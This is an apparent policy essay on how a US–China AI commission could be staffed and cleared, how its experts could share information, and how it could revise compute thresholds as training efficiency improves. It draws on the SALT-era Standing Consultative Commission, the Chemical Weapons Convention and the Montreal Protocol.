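Financial rules do not address objections to a candidate's past employer. In April 2026 the White House pushed Collin Burns out of the top job at CAISI after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. Selling shares would not have removed that objection. CAISI's next head, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government that rejects people because of a past employer will have trouble finding anyone who has done that work.

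Political loyalty tests would also make the experts less believable. Graybeal warned in 1979 that if the intelligence agencies became known as for or against SALT, nobody would trust their judgments about Soviet compliance. CAISI faces the same danger because it assesses Chinese companies' models as well as American ones. If its assessments seem to change with the administration's trade policy, Chinese experts will have a reason to ignore its measurements too.

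Laboratory staff avoid some of these problems. Sandia belongs to the Energy Department, but a subsidiary of Honeywell runs it, so its scientists are company employees who do government work under contract. The civil service ceiling does not apply to them, and most of them have no stake in a company that trains AI models. They are probably the best source of expertise on hardware and weapons risks. They have less contact with the AI companies than CAISI does, so they are a weaker choice for testing how models behave.

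Part-time advisers would be difficult to use in Geneva. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, stepped down in March 2026 when he reached the 130-day annual limit for temporary government employees. The SCC's third session in 1974 ran for 57 weekdays. Two sessions of that length would leave a part-time adviser 16 days a year for everything else, including preparation. Part-time advisers would be more useful on a panel at home.

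### An illustration: a delegation of twelve

Neither government has proposed a delegation like this one. It adapts the SCC's pattern to the United States, on the assumption that the agreement covers incidents, evaluations and large-scale computing.

| Seat | Likely home | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | State Department, appointed by the President | Leads the delegation and settles what the groups cannot |
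| Deputy commissioner | Pentagon, a general or admiral | Chairs working groups and speaks for the military on AI |
| Executive secretary | State Department, permanent | Keeps the joint draft texts and the record |
| Lawyer | State Department, permanent | Checks that new wording stays within the agreement |
| Evaluation specialist | CAISI, permanent | Designs tests and agrees on how to score them |
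| Training specialist | University, on secondment | Defines training runs and how to count their computing |
| Hardware engineer | National laboratory | Defines chips and clusters and plans inspections |
| Weapons-risk specialist | National laboratory | Advises on nuclear, biological and chemical tests |
| Incident specialist | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Drafts the rules for alerts and helps to interpret them |
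| Intelligence adviser | Intelligence agencies | Advises on what the delegation can safely say |
| Two interpreters | State Department | Interpret at meetings and compare the English and Chinese texts |

Five of the twelve are technical specialists, a larger share than in the group that wrote the submarine rules. Even so, one hardware engineer could not cover both chip design and a data centre's power supply. For a working group on counting chips, the commissioner would bring in two or three more engineers and let the weapons-risk specialist go home, much as Graybeal's delegation brought in Atkinson for submarines.

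As in 1973, the deputy comes from the Pentagon because the Pentagon is less likely to reject a rule later if military officers help to draft it, in this case a rule on human control of weapons. If the agreement left out military AI, a senior Commerce Department official would be a better choice, because that department houses CAISI and runs the export controls on chips.

The executive secretary, the lawyer and the evaluation specialist should be permanent, so that they can explain to a new commissioner why a text is worded as it is. No company employee would have a seat. The training specialist is the most likely to need help from the companies, and would get it through the panel at home.

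China could fill most of the same seats, but from different kinds of institutions. The commissioner might come from the Foreign Ministry or the Commerce Ministry, and the deputy from the CAC, which can require companies to comply. The evaluation specialist would probably come from a state-backed laboratory, and the hardware engineer from a research body under the industry ministry. The planning commission would also need a seat, or a firm role in backstopping the group from home, because it has a lot of influence over chips and data centres.

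The two delegations do not need to match seat for seat, and the SCC's never did. But for each working group, both governments would have to send someone who understands the subject and can get answers from officials at home. If CAISI's evaluator faced a diplomat, or a Shanghai scientist faced a trade official, the two could do little more than exchange prepared statements.

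## How could the experts be cleared, and what could they tell each other?

In May 1974 the American and Soviet naval experts argued about what a satellite could see of a converted submarine, and neither side produced a photograph. A sharp enough picture might have settled the argument, but it would also have shown the other delegation how good the cameras were. Experts on a commission need a security clearance to see their own government's secrets, and separate permission for what they tell the other side about them. The SCC's privacy rule didn't help decide what they could tell the other side, because it only kept outsiders from hearing.

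### The intelligence officer in the delegation

The American side of the SCC included a senior intelligence officer who represented the Director of Central Intelligence. In his prepared statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Graybeal said this officer advised the delegation on protecting "sources and methods", meaning the people and equipment that collect intelligence and the ways they do it. Such concerns largely determined how the Americans worded a complaint, but Graybeal knew of no case in which they had stopped the United States from raising one. He added that if the stakes were high enough, the government could "lay the pictures on the table", as it had in the Cuban missile crisis.

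Telemetry worried him most. Intercepted telemetry was a critical source on how foreign missiles performed while their makers were still testing them, according to a history published by the NSA (2016). Suppose the Soviets had encrypted the signal from one fuel gauge and the Americans had objected. The objection would have revealed that American stations could receive that signal and pick it out from the others, and that analysts had no better way to get the same information. Each follow-up question would have revealed a little more. Graybeal called this a "slippery slope". (New START later had each side hand over recordings of agreed launches, so neither had to reveal what it could intercept.)

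He also thought that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating. In 1975, an expert could easily have reduced that uncertainty. Before each session, American analysts estimated what the Soviets would report about their launchers. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that the analysts expected six submarine launchers that time above the level at which the Soviets had to start scrapping old ones. The Soviets reported 23, and the analysts later confirmed that figure. If an American adviser had shown surprise in Geneva, the Soviets could have worked out that the American estimate was seventeen short.

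AI talks would have the same problem. If an American engineer asked about an undeclared cluster in a particular building, Chinese officials would want to know whether a satellite, an informant or a hacked network had revealed it. The delegation's intelligence officer would need to understand machine learning well enough to notice when a technical question could reveal a source. Otherwise, the officer might block harmless questions and allow revealing ones.

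### What Soviet diplomats were not told

The Soviets also kept secrets from members of their own delegation. At a formal session early in SALT, the delegation's head, Deputy Foreign Minister Vladimir Semenov, became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger, and Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer, broke in to correct him. According to Allison (1974) in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, Ogarkov then asked a senior American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, since such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

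The story is second-hand, but people who took part in the talks describe similar habits. The delegate who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recalled in WGBH's interview *Strategic Arms Limitation* that for Soviet officers such conversations would previously have been "tantamount to treason". When a young captain on the delegate's staff asked a Soviet officer what his side called its missiles, the officer said they had no names. The captain asked how his friends knew which one he meant, and the officer looked up at the sky and said, "They know."

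In a transcript held by the National Security Archive, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, says that the Foreign Ministry used American names for Soviet weapons because the Russian ones were secret. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, why the negotiators could not visit a factory or airfield to see the bombers they were discussing, but it was impossible. Dobrynin sent telegrams about the "Backfire" bomber but saw it only in a photograph in an American magazine.

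He also claimed that the Soviets never volunteered a figure for their nuclear arms, but waited for the Americans to offer one and then accepted or adjusted it (*SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, transcript edited by Savranskaya and Welch, 1994). This cannot be quite right for the end of the talks, because SALT II came with an agreed database of both sides' weapons.

The secrecy seems to have been looser in Geneva than in Moscow. Dobrynin praised the Geneva team, whose soldiers, diplomats and KGB officers worked closely together. By 1974 Karpov, a diplomat, was arguing with the Americans about hull liners, with a Soviet naval captain there to advise him. A working group gave a civilian official a reason to learn about the weapons. A Chinese diplomat who depends on outside specialists to explain AI might benefit in the same way.

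### How long an American clearance takes

The United States has three main levels of classified information: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Intelligence agencies restrict their most sensitive material further, and the Energy Department runs its own clearances for nuclear weapons information. A specialist needs an agency or contractor to sponsor an application for a clearance. Investigators then check the applicant's background, and an adjudicator decides under a single set of criteria, the Security Executive Agent's *SEAD 4*. Someone who holds a clearance may still see only the information their job requires.

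The time a clearance takes depends on which part of the process one measures. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives figures for the whole government, while ClearanceJobs reports officials' figures for Defense Department contractors.

| What the figure covers | Average days | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First checks, after which a person in a high-risk job can often start work | 24 | Performance Accountability Council |
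| Background investigation for a high-risk job, all cases | 82 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole process for a high-risk job, fastest 90 per cent of cases | 148 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole process for a contractor's first Secret clearance | 197 | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole process for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance | 243 | ClearanceJobs |

The contractor's 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. More investigators would therefore shorten only the investigation, which is less than half of the wait.

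Government-wide clearance times fell during the first half of 2026. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance had lengthened from 2022 to 2025. The improvement may not last, because the number of cases waiting for investigation rose in one quarter from 101,000 to 121,000. According to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers, GAO also checked 42 of the government's timeliness statistics and found 36 of them inaccurate.

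A delegation should therefore allow about eight months for a specialist who has never held a clearance. Transferring an existing clearance can be much faster, and the same guide puts the average within the Pentagon at one day. This is a practical reason to start with laboratory scientists and serving officials, although it favours people who already work on secret subjects over those who know the newest models.

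### Foreign birth, family and contacts

People who are not American citizens cannot get a clearance. The government can instead give them a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret and covers one programme or project, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that carries out most background investigations. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways limits this to rare cases where the person has an unusual skill that a project urgently needs and no citizen with that skill could be cleared. The checklist also rules out temporary access while the person waits for the authorization.

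Citizens born abroad can qualify for a clearance, but their families and contacts can count against them. Under the guideline on foreign influence, as quoted by the law firm Tully Legal, foreign contacts and interests are a concern "if they result in divided allegiance". Adjudicators consider which country is involved and how close the relationship is. Suppose a researcher in California telephones her parents in Shanghai every week. An adjudicator could refuse her a clearance without doubting her loyalty, because Chinese officials could put pressure on her parents.

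Disputed cases can take far longer than the averages. In one case, decided by administrative judge Harvey (2026), the applicant submitted the form on 13 May 2024. DCSA set out its objections in September 2025, and the judge refused the clearance over foreign influence on 21 April 2026. The process took just over 23 months, about as long as a secondee from a university would normally serve.

These rules matter a great deal for AI because so many of its leading researchers in the United States come from abroad. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace and an even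 weaker one to present citizenship, and the survey is four years old. But it suggests that well over half of the best-qualified people would be ineligible for a clearance or would face questions about relatives abroad.

Excluding the Chinese-educated group would particularly harm a US–China commission, because these experts can read Chinese technical papers and would notice when the English and Chinese versions of a definition differed.

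Much of the work requires no secret information. The formula for calculating the size of a training run and the speeds of Nvidia's chips are public. In the illustrative delegation of twelve, the weapons-risk specialist and the intelligence adviser would need a clearance to do their jobs, but the training specialist probably wouldn't. But a delegation's instructions are usually secret, so an uncleared expert would have to leave the room when colleagues discussed them. Kissinger, for example, told Graybeal which points he could give up, and an adviser who repeated that to the Soviets would have undermined the American negotiating position.

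### Chinese secrecy and travel limits

China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in 2024. The law covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy, and sorts secrets into three levels. People whose jobs involve secrets need permission to travel abroad. For a period after they leave such a job, the authorities can still restrict their travel and choice of work.

The revision also added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. The category is broad enough that a laboratory's failed experiments or chip supply could plausibly fall into it, so a careful Chinese expert would ask for approval before discussing almost anything unpublished. An American might mistake the expert's silence for evasion when the expert didn't yet have permission to speak.

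Reported travel limits also cover people outside secret jobs. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in bargaining. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities on their return. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had been required to hand in their passports. These are press accounts, and the Chinese government has not published a general ban.

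Such limits would not stop an official delegation, because Beijing would authorise it. But they would make it harder to bring in a company engineer at short notice, or for the two sides' specialists to keep in touch between sessions. It would help to meet in Geneva or in another third country, such as the United Arab Emirates, where unofficial US–China talks have already taken place.

### Export controls and company secrets

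An expert can break the law without revealing anything classified. American export controls cover technology as well as goods, and "technology" includes the information needed to develop or produce a controlled item, so an engineer can export it by explaining it aloud. The rules treat telling a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so it makes little difference whether the engineer talks to a Chinese citizen in Geneva or in California.

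Published information can generally be shared without a licence. An American hardware engineer could tell a Chinese colleague how many operations a second an H100 performs, since Nvidia advertises the number, but would need a licence to explain how to manufacture the chip. Cases between these two are harder. For instance, the Chinese side might ask why a proposed seal would not survive the heat inside a server, and a full answer might require unpublished details of the chip's packaging.

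China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Neither article discusses government talks, but a Chinese specialist who described an unpublished way of linking clusters in such talks might reasonably worry that this counted as an export.

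Both governments would do well to settle this before the first meeting, with a licence or exemption that names the commission and the subjects it covers. Since there are exemptions for published work, a simpler method is for a government to publish whatever it is willing for the other side to know, and then let its experts discuss it freely. Everyone else would learn it too, which rules this method out for tests on biological weapons.

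Company secrets need separate treatment, because a government licence does not give officials the right to disclose them. An American official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. The companies that volunteer their models for CAISI's tests might stop if they thought the results would reach a Chinese competitor. CAISI would therefore need their written consent for each kind of information it wanted to share. Companies would probably be more willing to release a description of a test than their models' scores.

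### Starting work before the full clearance

A 243-day wait for a clearance would take up a third of a two-year secondment. Temporary access after the first checks could cut the wait to a few weeks, though not for non-citizens. The government would risk the full investigation turning up a problem after the expert had seen secret material. It could limit the damage by showing experts with temporary access only the delegation's instructions and keeping intelligence reports for people with full clearances.

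A government could also divide its experts into a cleared tier and an open one. The open tier would draft definitions from public information. The cleared tier would compare the drafts with intelligence and send back questions that did not reveal why they were being asked, such as "Would this still cover two sites joined by an ordinary internet line?" Non-citizens could work in the open tier, though the government might not want them to represent it abroad.

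The drawback of having two tiers is that people with different information would have to agree on one text. An expert in the open tier might reject a change that seemed pointless because the cleared colleague who wanted it could not explain why. Taken too far, the division would repeat the problem of the Soviet delegation of 1969, whose leader knew less about the weapons than the general beside him. At least one cleared member should therefore understand the technical work well enough to attend both tiers' meetings.

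### Agreeing in advance on what to disclose

Officials can save a lot of time by deciding before a meeting what their experts may say. The Pentagon already does this for officials who work with allied forces, in letters that set out what kinds of information they can share and within what limits. The two delegations can also agree on boundaries for a particular discussion. In talks on nuclear command shortly before the Soviet Union broke up, one participant stressed that the American side was not proposing an exchange that would touch on state secrets, according to another document at the National Security Archive.

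The following list is an illustration of what an American delegation might carry. Neither government has published one.

| Subject | The expert may say | The expert must ask first |
|---|---|---|
| An AI incident | When it began, what kind of system it affected, whether the owner can still stop it | How the government found out |
| A cybersecurity test | The type of task, the number of attempts, the scoring rule | Any software flaw that is not yet public |
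| A biological weapons test | The level of skill it is meant to detect | The questions and the model's answers |
| A training run | How to count the operations | A company's unpublished total |
| Chips | Published speeds and power use | How the government traces smuggled ones |

Several agencies would have to approve every line of the list, and it would need frequent changes as companies published new results. Following the list could also reveal which topics were sensitive. If an American expert answered nine questions about clusters and then asked to consult Washington on the tenth, the Chinese side would learn that the tenth mattered. The expert could avoid that by also delaying answers to some harmless questions.

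No one writing a list could have anticipated Karpov's objection that the American rule would leave a submarine with two humps. Experts think of new objections during discussion, which is the main reason to have them meet. A list therefore works best if an official at home can approve additions within a day.

### Answering yes or no

Some methods let one country check a fact about an object without seeing the underlying data. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation equipment that measured radiation from a plutonium weapon component inside a closed container. The equipment hid the readings and displayed only red or green lights to show whether the object met agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium.

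Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) that does not depend on electronics to hide the readings. An inspector wants to know whether a warhead matches one that both sides accept as genuine. The host knows how many neutrons each detector should count if it does, say *N*, and secretly loads the detector beforehand with a count of *M* − *N*, where *M* is a number both sides know. The measurement then adds *N*:

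(*M* − *N*) + *N* = *M*

If the warhead matches, every detector ends at *M*, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about its design. A fake leaves some detectors too high or too low. The inspector chooses at random which set of loaded detectors to use on which warhead, so the host can't safely adjust a set to suit a fake. Researchers have tested the idea on simple metal objects, but no treaty has used it.

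For AI, the simplest equivalent is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If a Chinese laboratory gave inspectors the hash of a model in March and the same calculation produced the same code in June, they could be confident that nobody had changed the model, without getting a copy of it. The inspectors would have to watch the calculation or trust the machine that did it. They could not learn from the hash what the model can do, and even a harmless correction to the model would change the code completely.

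Yes-or-no answers could also protect secret tests. Each side might run its own biological weapons questions on a model whose weights are public and report only whether the score exceeded an agreed level. But repeated answers can reveal more than either side intends. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, someone who can choose a new level each time needs only seven answers to find the exact score, because seven answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. The two sides would therefore have to limit how often anyone could ask.

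They would also have to agree on who builds the equipment. The host fears that a foreign machine will record too much, while the inspector fears that the host's machine will report a pass whatever it measures. One solution is to build several identical machines and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart. That costs more and takes longer, and neither side could use this method with a machine that had already measured something secret.

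A single answer is also of little use when the two sides disagree. The American and Singaporean institutes could explain their different mathematics scores only because they exchanged code and logs. If they had reported only whether the model scored above 95 per cent, one would have said yes and the other no, and neither could have worked out why.

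## How could the groups keep up with the technology?

The 1974 rules for scrapping missile submarines still worked a decade later because submarines had changed little. A limit on the computing used to train AI would become outdated sooner. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a limit that rules out a dangerous model this year may permit it next year.

### Two speeds

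The SCC had to meet at least twice a year, and it held eight sessions in its first three years, according to the CIA's list. The first session opened on 30 May 1973, and the governments signed the first dismantling procedures 13 months later. The delegations were in session for only 169 days of that time.

This pace suited the weapons. The Minuteman III missile and the B-52H bomber entered service before the SCC existed, and the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *New START* (2010) still lists both as existing types. AI chips age faster, and developers stop using a leading chip for frontier models a median of 3.9 years after its release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends.

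Training efficiency changes faster still, but nobody knows exactly how fast. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5, but gives most weight to the cost of running models rather than training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also uses the cost of running models and gets about 3.

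Direct comparisons between models give higher and more erratic results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training and found that the training needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. It calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar approach to estimate how quickly developers can match an existing capability.

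If developers need *r* times less computing each year to get the same result, a threshold left unchanged for *t* years becomes *r*ᵗ times looser. The table gives this factor for the efficiency estimates, along with the growth in the hardware figures over the same periods.

| Quantity | Factor per year | Over six months | Over 13 months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, pooled estimate | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | Tadepalli |
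| Efficiency, from running costs | 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | *The Price of Progress* |
| Training efficiency, best guess | 10 | 3.2 | 12 | Epoch AI |
| Training efficiency, high estimate | 60 | 7.7 | 84 | MIRI |
| Speed of a single chip | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

Ho's figure is probably the best one for setting a limit on training, because it accounts for better data and the later stages of training, which most estimates leave out or only partly capture. But it is one specialist's informal judgement, and Ho acknowledges that it might easily change.

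At Ho's rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 8 × 10²² after 13 months and 10²² after two years to keep ruling out the same models. A single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed could perform 10²² operations in under ten months, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips rather than data centres. At Tadepalli's rate, the limit after two years would be 1.6 × 10²³, which would take the same chip nearly 13 years. Specialists cannot yet say precisely what the rate is, so a commission might be able to keep lowering the threshold for only a couple of years or for much longer.

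The total supply of AI computing power is also growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that each year the computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold and a dollar buys about 49 per cent more performance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A limit on the number of chips in a cluster would weaken as the chips got faster. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this by setting its cluster limit at the computing power of 16 H100s.

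A fixed threshold can also become too strict, especially if it triggers reporting rather than a ban. The largest training runs use about five times more computing each year, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers ordinary ones. American export controls had this problem with computers. In 1998 exporters had to notify the government before selling China a machine capable of more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the government had raised the threshold to 190 billion, because common business machines had passed the earlier thresholds.

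### What the threshold misses

A training threshold does not count the computing a model uses once it is in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that newer methods improve a model's abilities by giving it more computation at that stage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

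The amount of computing used in training is also a poor guide to which model is more advanced. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and used 3 per cent of the computing.

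The yearly factor may also differ between thresholds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help large training runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of improved algorithms might reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 20, less than the gain from better hardware. At the scale of the largest runs in 2023, the reduction was a factor of thousands, and 72 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from switching to the Transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. Ho points out that the study extrapolated from experiments about five orders of magnitude smaller than those runs. But if the study is right, a rule covering both 10²² and 10²⁵ operations would need a different correction for each, and most of the correction could come in one jump.

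A commission could instead track what models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate it would grow 2.6-fold between half-yearly sessions and about eightfold in 13 months. For a commission, the measure has the advantage of reflecting improvements from more computing as well as from better methods. But it covers only software and research tasks, and both governments would have to trust the tests.

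### Letting the commission change the rules

The SCC could amend its own dismantling procedures, and New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission could make changes to the Protocol and annexes that did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". The Bilateral Consultative Commission cited this power, granted by Article XV, in its agreements of October 2015, April 2017 and October 2017. Each took effect on the day the commissioners signed it, and neither legislature had to vote. The changes were small. One replaced two items in the list of American radiation detectors, and the last only shifted some reporting dates for 2018.

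The agreements don't record how long the delegations took to negotiate them, so the process may have started slowly even though it ended quickly. The commission also didn't use the power until more than four years after the treaty entered into force. That delay was reasonable for a list of neutron detectors, but it would be far too long for a compute threshold.

The bigger difficulty is legal. A commission could use a power like this to add a new number format to the formula for chip speed, or to correct the method for counting operations. But lowering a threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ would ban training runs that had been legal, so it would be hard to argue that the change left rights and obligations unaffected. This is the most urgent kind of change, and it would therefore need an amendment and, in the United States, probably the Senate's consent if the agreement were a treaty.

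The two governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on a range in advance. For example, the treaty could set the limit at 10²⁴ and authorise the commission to lower it as far as 10²². That would cover two years of progress at Ho's rate and five at Tadepalli's. Legislators would be able to see the strictest limit they were approving. No government has proposed such a range.

MIRI's draft would let a technical body revise its thresholds, and would also restrict research into more efficient training. If governments could enforce the research restriction, the thresholds would need fewer revisions. But restricting research is much more intrusive than revising thresholds, since the evidence of a better algorithm may be a few pages of code. Under the milder European approach, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless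 the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. This procedure would work fairly well for a two-country commission where each government could object.

An AI agreement could also let either country bring a new training method to the commission, as New START did for new kinds of weapons. Raising a question would get experts working on it before the method was in general use, though it would not settle the question.

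### Yearly decisions, formulas and expiry dates

If the commissioners set the threshold once a year, as New START's did with missile telemetry, it would still fall behind by a factor of ten between decisions at Ho's rate. The governments would also have to decide what would happen if they failed to agree. Under New START, the parties exchanged no telemetry without a decision, but for a compute threshold it would be safer to keep the last agreed figure in force.

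A formula could lower the limit without a meeting:

limit after *t* years = original limit / *r*ᵗ

The negotiators would then have to agree on *r*, and any error would compound each year. If they chose 3 and the true rate was 10, the limit would be 11 times too high after two years. If they chose 10 and the true rate was 3, it would be 11 times too low and would ban many models that nobody had meant to include.

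An average rate also hides uneven progress. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* found that the average gain of 49 per cent a year was made up of about 6 per cent a year up to mid-2024 and roughly a doubling each year afterwards, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A formula based on the average would have been too fast in the first period and too slow in the second. Formulas are therefore better as a stopgap between reviews than as a replacement for them.

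Expiry dates force a review, but they give the most power to whichever government likes the rule least, because it only has to wait for the rule to lapse. The interim agreement of 1972 was to last five years, and both countries said they would keep observing it after it expired in 1977. New START did not continue in this way after it expired. If a definition of "training run" lapsed every two years, a government that wanted to train a larger model could stall the talks until the date passed. It would be better to treat the figure in the definition as out of date after two years, so that the commission has to meet and review it, but to keep applying the old figure in the meantime.

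One government acting alone can change its rules often. The United States has revised its chip export rules for China repeatedly since 2022, and in 2025 it tightened and then partly loosened them, as Epoch AI notes. Two governments that each have a veto would struggle to revise shared rules that often.

### What have standing panels achieved?

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous chemicals in schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors can check. Its Scientific Advisory Board advises the treaty's secretariat, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty took effect in 1997, but its members did not change the schedules until after the March 2018 attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. The attackers used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule.

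*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) traces the delay to the original negotiations. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but didn't propose listing them because they feared exposing their sources and drawing attention to a new weapon. A former Soviet chemist published the structures in 2009. The necessary knowledge therefore existed for years before governments used it. An AI group could face the same difficulty if one side's intelligence service discovered a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

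After the attack, the OPCW's director-general asked the board to collect information on new nerve agents. It reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks. The formal process then went as follows:

- Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021).
- Russia made a competing proposal of five parts in November.
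- The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the first proposal in January 2019 and declined to recommend Russia's in February. Russia objected in April, which sent both to the full membership.
- Russia dropped the fifth part of its proposal in September, and the members adopted both in November.
- The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, after the 180-day wait that the treaty requires, as OPCW (2020) records.

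That was 600 days after the first proposal. Most of the delay was political, but technical advice helped end it. The secretariat had found that the chemicals in the fifth part of Russia's proposal did not meet the treaty's criteria, and Costanzi and Koblentz give this as one reason Russia dropped them from the proposal.

The 180-day wait also had a drawback. Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks originated. If Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new rules. In an AI agreement, developers could use a similar wait to finish training runs that a new limit would ban.

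The delay was less dangerous because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, so using a Novichok was already illegal. An AI agreement could likewise combine a compute threshold with a general ban, such as one on building a model to design biological weapons. Graybeal's case for general wording supports this, since such wording lets a government object to something the numerical limits don't cover. But inspectors cannot plan a visit around a general ban, so they would still need the threshold to decide which data centres to examine.

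The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has been quicker. Its panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics report at least every four years, and the technology panel also reports annually. When the evidence shows greater harm, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The decision binds every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries ratify individually.

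The parties used both routes at a meeting in London in June 1990. The tighter limits took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992. The original treaty would have halved production of the main chemicals, but the London decision set a date for ending it. A second meeting, in 1992, brought that date forward.

| Change | Time | Threshold loss at 2.5 a year | Threshold loss at 10 a year |
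|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, tighter limits | 8 months from decision | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| SCC, first procedures | 13 months from first session | 2.7 | 12 |
| Chemical weapons schedules | 20 months from proposal | 4.5 | 44 |
| Montreal Protocol, amendment | 25 months from decision | 7 | 130 |

The Montreal figures leave out the time the panels and negotiators spent preparing the decisions, so they make that treaty look somewhat faster than it was. Its members can also tighten limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, but in a treaty between two countries neither can outvote the other.

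A US–China commission could still borrow the division of labour. A joint panel would publish an estimate of training efficiency, with its uncertainty, and the commissioners would decide how to respond. The panel would have to report more often than every four years. It would also need its own data, because even a yearly report can rely on old figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, took its estimate of a 2- to 6-fold yearly gain in efficiency from a study dated 2024.

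### Keeping the experts current

A delegation's technical knowledge goes out of date much faster than its knowledge of past negotiations. If METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow nearly fiftyfold during a two-year secondment. An engineer who had done no research in that time would be a poor judge of what the next model could do, while a lawyer who knew why the commissioners had rejected a particular wording would be just as useful as on the first day.

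The OPCW applies the same seven-year limit to nearly all its staff, but has had to make exceptions to keep experienced inspectors. An AI commission would do better with short terms for specialists in training and evaluation, and long ones for the executive secretary, the lawyer and at least one evaluator. It could stagger the short terms so that the specialists don't all leave in the same year.

The SCC's history offers some support for having both long-serving members and newcomers. Ustinov and Karpov stayed for about six years and could remember earlier bargains without looking them up. But a newcomer can notice what longer-serving members have stopped questioning. Commander Atkinson joined the submarine talks just before the two sides cleared up their confusion over "superstructure", though the minutes don't show that Atkinson spotted it.

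A specialist who returns to a university after two years will learn new methods there and could come back later. The government could keep a list of these specialists, keep their clearances active, and call on them when a question came up. This would avoid repeating the eight-month wait for a first clearance. The arrangement would work less well for specialists who joined an AI company, because they would have a conflict of interest.

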